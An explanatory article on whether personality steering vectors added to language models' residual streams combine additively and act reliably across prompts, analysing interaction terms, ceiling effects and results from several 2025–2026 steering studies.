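# Whether steering vectors for personality traits add together and work reliably across inputs

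## Trait steering vectors and the question of whether they combine

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change what it writes. A trait vector (many papers say "persona vector") is a steering vector for a trait of character or style, such as warmth, nervousness or a fondness for jokes. Steering leaves the model's trained weights unchanged and takes up no room in the prompt. It also requires little data, with *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) giving a figure of a few hundred synthetic example texts per vector.

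The obvious next step is to use several vectors at once. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) compares the usual picture of a trait vector to a slider. If vectors worked this way, a developer could make a tutoring program warm, candid and slightly funny by adding three of them. This requires the vectors to have predictable effects when combined, and each vector to have roughly the same effect whatever the prompt. A single vector's success on the prompts its makers tried doesn't establish either condition. Subbiah and colleagues point out that most studies steer for a handful of traits and apply one vector at a time.

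### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers before it predicts the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. They change with each prompt, while the model's weights are fixed after training.

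*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer's layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector for each token. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have written. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What a layer writes stays there until a later layer removes it. No single coordinate has a privileged meaning, because the model would behave the same if the whole space were rotated and the matrices that read from it and write to it were rotated to match. This is a good reason to look for traits in directions rather than in individual coordinates.

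A steering vector is added to the residual stream, just as each layer's output is. But only the stream itself is additive. The attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the current one, come from a softmax, which makes them sum to 1, and each layer's MLP is also non-linear. The model also rescales the stream to a standard size before each of these steps, a complication that Elhage and colleagues set aside for simplicity. Rescaling alone is enough to make two added vectors interfere with each other, because each vector's share of the stream shrinks as the total grows.

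### How researchers make a trait vector

The usual method comes from *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, 2025). *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to ten traits, the opposite poles of each of the Big Five personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and describes its stages in detail.

Building a trait vector starts with a strong language model, which receives a short description of the trait and writes five pairs of contrasting system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait, and the other calls for its absence or opposite. For the trait that Feng and colleagues label "consistent", one prompt calls for conventional, established methods and the other for novel ones. The same model writes a scoring guide and forty everyday questions,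 such as how a teacher should plan next year's curriculum. Half of the questions are used to make the vector, and the rest are held out to test it.

Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, made a vector for humour by contrasting jokes and puns with seriousness. The resulting vector points from serious to funny, which may not be the same direction as from neutral to funny.

The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. It must write the answers itself because the researchers need its activations while it writes. Some answers don't follow the instruction, so a second language model, often OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, gives each one a trait score from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. A separate coherence score, on the same scale, measures whether the text still makes sense. Subbiah and colleagues kept an answer to a trait-demanding prompt only if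 its trait score was above 50, and an answer to a trait-suppressing prompt only if it was below 50. Wu and Henriksson also required a coherence score of at least 50. If a model refuses to act out a trait, it produces no positive examples, so the researchers can't compute a vector. This happened when Zeng and colleagues instructed gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to be evil.

Next comes the subtraction. For every surviving answer the researchers record the residual stream at a given layer and average it over the tokens of the answer. They average again over all the answers that show the trait, do the same for those that do not, and take the difference in means:

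v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Both groups answer the same questions, so subtraction should mostly cancel content about topics such as curricula or coffee and leave the systematic differences between the groups. Ideally, only the trait remains, but the result may also include features that accompany it, such as longer answers or a chattier register, and subtraction doesn't separate them from the trait.

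The stream exists at every layer, so the procedure yields one vector per layer, and the choice of which to use greatly affects the result. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, Feng and colleagues tried layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 at a fixed strength. Averaged over the ten traits, the trait score was 71.4 at layer 20 and no higher than 57 at the other four. For carelessness it was 84.4 at layer 20, against 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a typical selection rule, which is to steer at each candidate layer and keep the one with the highest trait score among those with a coherence score of at least 50. Wu and Henriksson skipped the search and used one layer near the middle of each model for every trait. A weak result can therefore be due to a poorly chosen layer as well as to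 a trait that is hard to steer.

The last stage is the steering itself. While the model writes, the researchers replace the residual stream h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the coefficient, the number that sets the strength. A negative α pushes away from the trait. A coefficient of 1 adds the whole distance between the average answer without the trait and the average answer with it. If an ordinary, uninstructed answer starts somewhere between those two averages, a coefficient of 1 already carries the stream past the typical trait-showing answer, and a coefficient of 2 carries it well past.

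Strong steering makes a model's output less coherent, so Subbiah and colleagues tuned the layer and coefficient together for each trait. They tried whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at two layers, then steps of 0.1 around the best setting. They rejected any setting with an average coherence score below 75, a threshold they raised from the usual 50 to exclude repetitive text. Single-vector results from such a study therefore show how a vector performs at its best tuned setting, on the kind of question used to make it.

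Almost every number in this literature depends on one language model's rating of another's prose. Feng and colleagues compared GPT-4.1-mini's ratings with those of three human experts on 200 answers, using a five-point scale, and found an average correlation of 0.91. That is reassuring about the ratings, but the design used by Subbiah and colleagues is still circular, because the same judge selects the answers for building a vector and grades the vector's success on the tuning questions. If that judge has an odd idea of what counts as informal, the vector will reflect that idea and still score highly.

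### Adding vectors and adding effects

Adding two vectors from the same layer of the same model always produces another vector. But only experiments can show whether steering with the sum of a warmth vector and a nervousness vector makes the model write text that is both warm and nervous, each to the degree that the separate results would predict. The word "composition" can mean either adding the vectors or combining their effects, so the two are easy to confuse.

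The empirical question has a simple formula. Pick one trait to measure, and let E stand for the average trait score in a given condition: E(0) with no vector, E(a) with the first vector alone, E(b) with the second alone, and E(a,b) with both. The effects add if the change that both vectors produce together equals the sum of the changes that each produces alone. Moving everything to one side gives the interaction term:

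I = E(a,b) − E(a) − E(b) + E(0)

If the effects are additive, I is zero. When both vectors are meant to raise the score, a negative I means that they interfere, with one weakening the other's effect. A positive I means that together they raise the score more than their separate effects would predict.

Take a warmth vector a and a nervousness vector b, and measure nervousness. The numbers are invented.

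| Condition | Effects add | Vectors interfere |
|---|---|---|
| No vector, E(0) | 20 | 20 |
| Warmth vector alone, E(a) | 15 | 15 |
| Nervousness vector alone, E(b) | 60 | 60 |
| Both vectors, E(a,b) | 55 | 35 |
| Interaction term, I | 0 | −20 |

In both columns the combined score falls short of the 60 that the nervousness vector reaches alone. In the middle column the vectors don't interfere, because warmth lowers nervousness by the same five points in the combination as it does on its own. In the right-hand column the score is a further 20 points lower, and only this extra drop counts toward I.

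Not every study of combined vectors measures whether their effects add. Zeng and colleagues, who tested many pairs of traits, call a pair constructive if both traits score at least 50 and neither falls more than 20 points below its score under single steering. This is a sensible test of whether the mixture is usable, but it compares E(a,b) only with the score under the trait's own vector. If the warmth vector lowered nervousness by exactly 25 points both alone and in the combination, the pair would fail the test even though the effects added perfectly.

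The formula also assumes that every condition uses the same vectors at the same coefficients, but several common ways of combining vectors change one or the other. One of the four methods that Subbiah and colleagues tried takes the mean of the weighted vectors, which halves each coefficient when there are two vectors. Another first makes the vectors orthogonal (at right angles to each other) by removing what they share, which changes at least one of them. A trait may then appear weaker only because the model was steered less strongly toward it.

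A little calculus shows where a non-zero I can come from. Treat the score as a smooth function f of the residual stream. For small vectors a and b,

f(h + a + b) − f(h + a) − f(h + b) + f(h) ≈ aᵀHb

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at h, a measure of how f curves there. If f were linear near h, H would be zero and the effects of any two vectors would add. Where f curves, the result depends on how the two directions interact in that curvature. Orthogonal vectors satisfy aᵀb = 0, and this does not make aᵀHb zero, so a finding that two trait vectors stand at right angles is no proof that their effects add. H also depends on h, and h depends on the prompt. The same two vectors may add on one prompt and interfere on the next. (Steering vectors in practice are often too large for the approximation to give accurate numbers, but a large push into a curved function hardly makes additivity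 more likely.)

### What a score between 0 and 100 can hide

Trait scores have a floor and a ceiling, and these can distort I in either direction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's warmth score starts at 40, one vector raises it to 80, and another raises it to 85. If their effects added, the two together would raise it to 125. The scale stops at 100, so I is −25 at best, and the experimenter will report interference even if the effects added perfectly inside the model.

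A ceiling effect can also look like additivity. If a trait scores 96 without steering and stays there under either vector and under both, I is exactly zero, but there were no effects to add. Such cases are common because training has already pushed models toward agreeable traits. In Feng and colleagues' results, the unsteered model scores 96.1 for calm, and the calm vector changes this to 96.6 at a coefficient of 1 and 95.5 at 2. Dependability goes from 93.5 to 93.7 and 92.7 at the same coefficients. An experiment that combined these two vectors and measured calm or dependability would probably find near-perfect additivity, but this would not show that steering effects add.

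The distortion is subtler away from the ends. Adding a vector to the stream twice is the same as doubling its coefficient, so the same published scores, at coefficients 0, 1 and 2, give the interaction I of a vector with itself. For "outgoing" the scores are 45.4, 85.0 and 97.7, so I = 97.7 − 85.0 − 85.0 + 45.4 = −26.9, and the vector appears to interfere with itself. For "nervous" they are 13.0, 45.6 and 96.8, so I = +18.6, and the vector appears to reinforce itself.

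Part of this comes from the scale. Converting a score s to log-odds, the logarithm of s/(100 − s), removes the floor and ceiling. On that scale the two steps for "outgoing" are almost equal, 1.92 and 2.01, and the apparent interference disappears. The steps for "nervous" are 1.72 and 3.59, so the second dose has a larger effect than the first on both scales. A judge's rating is not a probability, and log-odds are only one of many possible conversions; they also magnify small rating errors near the ends. Still, the "outgoing" result shows that whether effects add can depend on the scale, so a claim of additivity is incomplete unless the scale is specified.

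Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, avoided the ceiling by measuring logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Logits have no upper or lower bound. The models answered multiple-choice questions in which one of two options expressed the trait, and Tan and colleagues measured the difference between the two options' logits. They preferred logits to probabilities because the logit difference probably responds more linearly to changes in activations. However, the experiment only measures a preference between two listed answers, and a model that picks the nervous option may still write a calm paragraph.

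### A good average and a bad case

Each E in the interaction term is an average over many prompts. Suppose a vector raises the trait score by 20 points on seven prompts out of ten and lowers it by 10 on the other three (invented numbers). A paper could accurately report an average effect of +11, but users with prompts like those three would get the opposite of the intended effect.

Tan and colleagues introduced a measure of steerability that works for single inputs as well as whole datasets. They steered at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, plotted the logit difference against the coefficient, and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. A steep upward slope means the output moves readily in the intended direction as the coefficient rises, and a slope near zero means the vector has little effect. On some inputs, called anti-steerable, the slope is negative, so raising the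 coefficient reduces the trait.

The slope of the averaged curve equals the average of the individual slopes, because fitting a line is a linear operation. For example, two inputs with slopes of +2 and −0.5 give a dataset a steerability of 0.75. A dataset can therefore seem steerable even when many of its inputs shift the wrong way. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports a positive average effect for every type of extraction prompt, although 29% to 43% of all samples shifted in the opposite direction.

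The interaction term, I, is also averaged over prompts. If two vectors reinforce each other by 20 points on half of the prompts and interfere by 20 points on the other half, the average I is zero and the pair appears additive. An experimenter who kept the four scores for each prompt would see that the interaction varies between prompts.

Reliability and additivity are separate properties, so evidence about one does not settle the other. Suppose vector a adds 20 points to a trait score on one prompt and subtracts 10 on another, while vector b adds 10 on both. If using them together adds 30 points on the first prompt and none on the second, their effects add exactly on both prompts, but a is still unreliable. Two vectors may also work on every prompt when used alone but interfere with each other whenever they are combined.

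### Recombination in thought

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition on how the parts of thoughts recombine, which he called the generality constraint. It says that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. For example, a person who can think that the kettle is full and that the bath is hot can also think that the kettle is hot and that the bath is full. If someone could think the first two thoughts but not the other two, we would begin to doubt that they had separate ideas of a kettle, a bath, being full and being hot.

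Conceptual content is made of parts that the thinker can freely recombine in other thoughts. Nonconceptual content represents something even though its bearer lacks, or does not use, the concepts needed to state it. Perception is the standard example, since a person can see the exact shade of a green door without having a concept of precisely that shade.

It takes further argument to infer that a model may represent nervousness nonconceptually because its steering vector fails alongside some other vectors or on some prompts. The inference relies on the thought that, if nervousness were a part the model could combine with any other, one might expect its vector to work in all these cases. But Evans's condition concerns which thoughts a thinker can have, whereas an interaction term concerns what happens to a score when someone changes activations from outside. Philosophers also dispute how much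 Evans's constraint demands.

### Three views of trait vectors

The building-block view, which Feng and colleagues state most plainly, is that traits are nearly independent directions in activation space that can be scaled, added and subtracted with predictable results. The style view is that a trait vector changes the manner of an output whose content the prompt has largely fixed, so the size and even the sign of its effect depend on the context. The method view is that steering results are evidence about the steering procedure more than about how the model represents a trait. It relies on the argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) that a vector's success does not show that it is the model's own direction for that trait.

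The building-block and style views come mostly from engineering papers, where the word "concept" rarely has its philosophical sense. Calling nervousness a concept in these papers usually means that some direction in the activations correlates with nervous text. That correlation doesn't establish whether the model can use the direction in the way Evans required of a thinker.

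## The view that trait vectors are building blocks that add

The building-block view starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a neural network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. If so, the more strongly a text expresses a concept, the further its activations lie along that direction. The idea is older than persona vectors. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* describes TCAV, a method for explaining a network's predictions that trains a linear classifier on labelled examples of a concept and treats the resulting direction as the concept itself.

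Steering changes a model's activations along a direction, whereas a classifier only reads them. The building-block view therefore requires a stronger form of the hypothesis, in which adding a direction makes the model write as though the concept were present. It also requires that the directions for different traits not interfere with one another.

### Why vectors at right angles should add

Suppose that later layers detect nervousness by projecting the residual stream h onto a nervousness vector b, which gives the number b·h. If someone adds a warmth vector a, the reading becomes

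b·(h + a) = b·h + b·a

When a and b are orthogonal, b·a is zero, so adding the warmth vector doesn't change the nervousness signal that later layers receive. When they overlap, part of the warmth vector registers as nervousness. A stream with thousands of dimensions has room for many directions that barely overlap. Overlap is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. For two random directions in d dimensions, its absolute value is typically about 1/√d, or roughly 0.017 when d is 3,500.

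Since right angles alone don't guarantee additivity, the view needs a further assumption, that the score depends on each reading separately:

f(h) = p(a·h) + q(b·h)

Here p and q can be any functions, linear or nonlinear. If a and b are orthogonal, adding both vectors changes the p term as a alone would and the q term as b alone would, so the interaction term I is zero at every strength. If the model instead multiplies the readings, so that f(h) = (a·h)(b·h), then I equals |a|²|b|², and the effects don't add even though a and b are orthogonal. A model that sounded nervous mainly when it was also being warm would behave somewhat like this.

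### Directions for hundreds of concepts

The broadest support for usable concept directions comes from a study by Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues, published in *Science* in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), they identified and adjusted 512 concepts in five classes, ranging from fears and moods to locations, in open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. This took less than a minute on one graphics processor and fewer than 500 training examples per concept. They also found newer and larger models easier to steer. They identified the concepts with an algorithm called the Recursive Feature Machine, so their success doesn't depend on the difference-in-means method.

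Ham reports in *Technique to extract concepts from AI models can help steer and monitor* that the researchers could also steer toward several concepts at once by combining the concepts' representations. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that language models "have these concepts in them, but they're not all actively exposed".

All this makes it plausible that a model has many directions that researchers can use together, but it doesn't establish how much of each effect remains when they are combined. A text can show two concepts while expressing each at half the strength it would have alone. A location and a mood are probably also easier to keep apart than two moods.

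*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model with concept directions built into its architecture. Each concept's embedding is a model parameter, so its direction doesn't have to be estimated from examples afterwards. To steer toward several concepts, the researchers add the concepts' embeddings and rescale the sum to length 1. If two embeddings are orthogonal and equally long, each has about 71% of the strength it would have alone, so this method dilutes them less than averaging does.

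### Arithmetic with ten personality vectors

The most direct case for this view in personality comes from Feng and colleagues, who tested single vectors on PersonalityBench, a set of about 90 situational questions for each Big Five trait. GPT-4o rated answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 1 to 5. They summed the ratings for the two opposite poles of each trait, for a maximum of 10. The vectors averaged 9.60, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning and 8.39 for a prompt that named the trait with one adjective.

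They tested the arithmetic with the BFI-44, a 44-item questionnaire on which people normally rate themselves. Language models' reports of their own traits often differ from their behavior, so they had GPT-4o turn each item into an everyday situation, such as preparing for an important job interview. GPT-4.1-mini then rated the steered model's response from 1 to 5.

For most vectors, scores rose almost in a straight line as the coefficient went from −1 to 2, with correlations above 0.9. Scores for the dependable vector levelled off, probably because of the ceiling on scores. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors produced high extraversion and agreeableness scores. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Subtracting the solitary vector from the outgoing one raised extraversion more than the outgoing vector alone.

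These scores moved in the expected directions, but that doesn't establish additivity, which is about how far they move. Subtracting the solitary vector also hardly tests combination, because vectors for opposite poles point in strongly opposed directions. Subtracting solitary from outgoing therefore mostly adds more of outgoing.

Feng and colleagues then built a system called PERSONA-FLOW that uses this arithmetic in conversations. Before each reply, the model reads a description of its character and the latest message, and predicts a coefficient between −2 and 2 for each Big Five dimension. The system drops coefficients with a magnitude below 0.5, rescales the remaining vectors to a common length and adds them in the predicted proportions. In one example, a public defender had to decline a team lunch because of a court deadline. The system added one unit of the dependable vector and subtracted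 one unit of outgoing and half a unit of compassionate, which turned a polite excuse into a firmer refusal.

Across 800 such turns with 100 characters, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one in 73% to 91% of cases, depending on the model. When Feng and colleagues allowed only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, the figure for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 83.4% to 75.2%. This suggests that the amount of each trait matters, which fits the building-block view. However, their judging template labels the replies "steered" and "non-steered" and puts the steered one first, so some of the margin may be due to bias. A preference for steered over unsteered replies also doesn't show whether the effects add.

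### Inventive and nervous together

In their most precise test, Feng and colleagues add the inventive vector to the nervous vector, each with a coefficient of 1, and measure three traits.

| Steering | Inventive score | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive vector | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous vector | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both vectors | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

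If the effects add, the two vectors together should give an inventive score of 88.2 and a nervous score of 45.4. The observed scores were 87.9 and 44.8, so the interaction terms are −0.3 and −0.6. The side effects on carelessness, which neither vector targets, also add. The inventive vector raises carelessness by 0.7 points and the nervous vector raises it by 7.7, so from a baseline of 2.8 the predicted score is 11.2, which matches the observed score.

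This result fits the building-block view very closely, but it concerns a single pair, which Feng and colleagues selected as approximately orthogonal, while Zeng and colleagues' study covers 171 trait pairs. The exact match on carelessness is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if the inventive vector had contributed nothing to the mixture's careless score, that score would have been 10.5, only 0.7 points lower. Feng and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores, and in their other experiment with two vectors the 95% confidence intervals range from ±0.9 to ±1.6 points.

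Several of their other vectors are far from orthogonal. Calm and dependable have a cosine similarity of 0.751, which is an angle of about 41 degrees. The similarity is 0.635 for outgoing and careless, and −0.714 for calm and careless. Feng and colleagues attribute these overlaps to stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable.

They argue that overlapping vectors still add as expected because the side effects of overlap stay small and predictable. The nervous vector has a cosine similarity of 0.601 with the careless vector, yet at a coefficient of 2 it raises nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by only 15.4. This is good evidence that one vector's side effects can be modest despite a large overlap. It doesn't show what happens when someone adds two overlapping vectors to get both traits, and Feng and colleagues report no table like the one above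 for such a pair.

### Outgoing and compassionate together

Feng and colleagues tested whether traits interfere with one another by holding the outgoing vector at a coefficient of 1 and varying the compassionate vector's coefficient from −1 to 2. They repeated the experiment at five neighbouring layers, with three runs per condition. The extraversion score stayed within 1.2 points of its value without the compassionate vector. Agreeableness changed by about five points per unit of the compassionate coefficient between −1 and 1. Feng and colleagues call this causal independence.

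Because the outgoing vector was present throughout, the experiment doesn't reveal whether it changed the compassionate vector's effect. Their single-vector results allow a comparison:

| Coefficient of the compassionate vector | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate score, no outgoing vector | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Agreeableness score, outgoing vector at 1 (layer 20) | 85.3 | 91.0 | 96.2 | 98.4 |

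At positive coefficients the rows nearly match, but both are close to the ceiling. At a coefficient of −1, the score has more room to move, and the rows differ by 13.5 points. Subtracting the compassionate vector lowers the score by 19.0 points without the outgoing vector, but by only 5.7 with it. The interaction term is 85.3 − 91.0 − 71.8 + 90.8 = +13.3, so the outgoing vector seems to cancel most of the drop.

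The comparison combines two experiments, and the score is labeled compassion in one and agreeableness in the other. Still, Feng and colleagues describe the same scoring protocol for both, and the other three columns agree to within 1.3 points. If the scores are comparable, the pair they offer as evidence of independence has a large interaction in the one condition where a ceiling effect could not hide it.

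Steering can also change behaviours other than the measured traits. Feng and colleagues found that the unsteered model gave unsafe answers 25.3% of the time on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The inventive vector raised this to 29.8%, and the consistent vector lowered it to 20.5%. They advise developers to test composite vectors for safety before deployment, which is sensible if tests of the individual vectors may not predict the combined effect. *SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark built around five steering methods, found severe entanglement between behaviours in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B when the method, model and target were poorly matched.

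### One vector at two strengths

The second unit of the nervous vector raises the judge's score more than the first (51.2 points versus 32.6), but the second unit of the inventive vector raises it much less than the first (7.7 points versus 25.1). Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same responses nearly the same scores as GPT-4.1-mini did, so these patterns are not specific to one judge.

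Correlations above 0.9 don't rule out such curves. The nervous scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the coefficient, even though they change eight times as much between coefficients of 1 and 2 as between −1 and 0.

The effects of two different vectors can add even when the response to each is curved. In the formula with separate readings, the effects of orthogonal vectors add however sharply p and q curve. The inventive and nervous vectors seem to be an example, since each has a curved response but their effects at a coefficient of 1 add almost exactly. Part of the curvature also disappears in log-odds, where the inventive vector's two steps are 1.49 and 1.17.

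Because of the curvature, a developer can't predict mixtures from one number per vector. They need the whole response curve over the range of strengths they intend to use.

Curvature matters more when vectors overlap. Adding the calm and dependable vectors, for example, pushes the residual stream twice along the direction they share. If the score curves in that direction, the combined effect will differ from the sum of the separate effects.

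### Vectors at separate layers

Earlier attempts to add vectors had mixed results. Teun van der Weij and colleagues largely failed when they summed several vectors and injected the total, while Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues succeeded in combining two instructions by injecting each vector at a different layer. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues argue that addition works when each vector is injected at the right layer and strength.

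They used Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion. They mainly steered the language and brevity of the reply, which are simpler attributes than personality. They too used the difference in means, for example between German and English text, but measured it only at the last token before the answer. For conciseness, they compared prompts that include a phrase such as "Be concise" with the same prompts without it.

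Kang and colleagues first tested each vector alone at four layers and five strengths. Language steering worked best early in the network, and conciseness steering worked best nearer the middle. In the smaller Llama model, they chose layer 6 for language and layer 14 for conciseness. They then combined the vectors, applying each at its own layer.

For language plus conciseness, Kang and colleagues score a mixture by taking the harmonic mean of the share of replies in the target language, the reduction in length, and a rating of whether the reply is relevant and coherent. The harmonic mean stays low if any part is low, so the score is a strict test of whether a mixture works. For instance, parts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.54, whereas their ordinary average is 0.70. However, Kang and colleagues compare the score with that of a prompt asking for the same attributes, which doesn't show whether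 the separate effects add.

Combining language with a third attribute, related to whether a model refuses requests, beat the prompt baseline on average in all four models. Language plus conciseness generally fell below its prompt baseline on average, and its scores varied more between languages. The smaller Llama model had the weakest results and the smaller Qwen model the strongest. Combining all three attributes beat prompting in every model, but scores varied more between languages than for either pair. Each combination has its own baseline, so this result doesn't cancel the weaker one for language plus conciseness.

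Part of the weakness may come from Kang and colleagues counting length in tokens. Some languages need more tokens than others to express the same content, so a brief reply in those languages can look long.

### The conjecture that orthogonality predicts success

Kang and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation for their results. The average cosine similarities between their language, conciseness and refusal-related vectors stay close to zero at all depths, although language and conciseness overlap slightly in later layers. Adding one vector should therefore not overwrite another. The researchers conjecture that vectors may need to be orthogonal to combine, and that cosine similarity may be a good predictor of whether a combination will succeed. If they are right, a developer could screen a pair of vectors by computing their cosine similarity before running any experiments.

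When Kang and colleagues compared languages, the large losses from combining vectors tended to occur where the cosine similarity was further from zero. In the larger Qwen model, for example, one combination scored lower than language steering only for German and Russian, the languages with the highest overlap in late layers. They call this preliminary support and acknowledge that the relationship is imperfect, but give no correlation coefficient.

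The explanation is also incomplete because the cosine similarities compare vectors from the same layer, but the language and conciseness vectors are added eight layers apart in the smaller Llama model and sixteen apart in the larger Qwen model. The layers in between have already responded to the language vector before the conciseness vector is added. The overlap that Kang and colleagues point to appears in late layers, where they injected neither vector. An early addition can persist in the residual stream, so late overlap could still matter. But the overlap was greater for languages that need more tokens, and in those languages a short reply may also count as long. Token counts could therefore produce both the overlap and the lower score, without one causing the other.

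Feng and colleagues hold that trait vectors still add when they overlap, but Kang and colleagues suspect that vectors must be nearly orthogonal to combine. Neither group measured the interaction term for two strongly overlapping trait vectors. Outgoing and careless would be a good pair to test because their cosine similarity is 0.635 and their unsteered scores, 45.4 and 2.8, leave room to rise. One unit of the careless vector already raises carelessness to 83.8, so the experiment would need smaller coefficients. Subbiah and colleagues removed the overlap by making vectors orthogonal before adding them.

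Adding vectors at separate layers may help less for personality than for language and brevity. Feng and colleagues found that layer 20 worked best for eight of the ten trait vectors, and the other two, calm and dependable, scored near the maximum at every layer. Moving one of two trait vectors to another layer would keep them apart but weaken the one that was moved. At a coefficient of 1, the outgoing vector gives a score of 84.4 at layer 20, but only 65.6 at layer 15 and 63.9 at layer 25.

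## The view that trait vectors adjust a style set by the context

On the style view, the amount of outgoingness that one unit of the outgoing vector adds to a text depends on what the model would have written without it, whereas on the building-block view it is about the same for any text.

Some sample answers published by Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, illustrate the point. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct how to recycle household items, under a system prompt that already called for jokes. Without steering, the answer had a trait score of 87.9 for humour and a coherence score of 78.3. One unit of the humour vector raised humour only to 91.2 and cut coherence to 45.6. At 2.5 units the answer was mostly the word "like", with a coherence score of 0.3. The prompt had used up nearly all the room for humour, so the vector mainly did damage. (These are single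 answers, chosen as illustrations.)

### Three attention heads

The most detailed evidence that a model handles manner separately from content comes from the same study. An attention layer has several parallel heads, each with its own attention weights, and writes the sum of their outputs to the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering the stream harms coherence because the stream also carries facts and other information, so they looked for where a trait enters it. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist who expects every effort to fail.

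They took the difference in means at the input and output of every attention and MLP block, and compared the vectors from layer to layer using cosine similarity. In the stream, the trait's direction changed gradually at first, then turned sharply at one attention block, in layer 20 of Qwen and layer 14 of Llama, and stayed nearly constant to the end of the network. Average activations on 1,000 ordinary questions turned at other layers, although the pattern in Qwen was somewhat similar. When the researchers steered the output of one block at a time, only those attention blocks produced a large rise in trait scores, except for hallucination in Qwen, where steering worked best at layer 19.

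Within the block, they gave each head i a contribution score:

sᵢ = (vᵢWᵢ) · v

Here vᵢ is the difference in means of the head's output, Wᵢ is the matrix that carries this output into the stream, and v is the difference in means for the whole attention block. The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the heads' scores add up to the squared length of v. Each score is a head's share of the trait direction, and it is negative if the head's contribution points against that direction.

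Heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen had high scores for every persona, as did heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. Izawa and colleagues call these style modulation heads. Steering any one of them raised trait scores, but the most effective head varied with the persona. In Llama, the researchers steered the same three heads for all six personas, but in Qwen they used three other heads, in layer 19, for hallucination.

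They then tested whether these heads are necessary. With system prompts that called for a persona, they set the outputs of high-scoring heads in Qwen to zero, first in layer 20, then also in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed about the same. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, didn't drop when they removed the heads in layer 20. Trait scores didn't fall sharply when they removed random heads, or high-scoring heads from two layers where steering had done little. Results for Llama were similar.

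So the models could still write sensible answers after losing much of the prompted persona, as one would expect if separate components controlled style. But the ablation removed heads from three layers, so it doesn't show that three heads alone produce the persona. The tests of content are also insensitive. In the steering experiments, MMLU scores moved by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. The coherence judge had instructions to ignore whether an answer was correct. Neither measure would show that a model had started to give different advice in equally good prose.

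Izawa and colleagues also compared five places to steer. For each one they varied the coefficient and calculated the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, the results were:

| Where the vector is added | Average humour score |
|---|---|
| Stream after the MLP (the usual place) | 17.8 |
| Stream after attention | 29.6 |
| Attention output, before it joins the stream | 28.9 |
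| The three style modulation heads | 60.7 |
| Those three plus heads that write against the trait | 41.1 |

They ran twelve such comparisons per model, trying both to bring out and to suppress each of six personas. Steering only the selected heads worked best in 11 of the twelve for Qwen and 9 for Llama. In Llama, it lost when they tried to bring out the three harmful personas. For example, steering the heads reached 38.5 for hallucination, while steering the stream after attention reached 56.3.

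Steering attention heads toward harmful personas also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than steering the residual stream did. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful responses are "not just stylistic artifacts" and arise from circuits that partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and instruction following. This is a substantial concession because it means that half of their personas are not purely stylistic.

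Izawa and colleagues also report that two larger models, Gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, have heads of this kind in several layers, and that the cosine comparison no longer picks out one layer. In the larger Qwen model, the best layer differs from trait to trait. They suggest that models with more capacity spread the function more widely, but the two models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture, so size may not be the reason.

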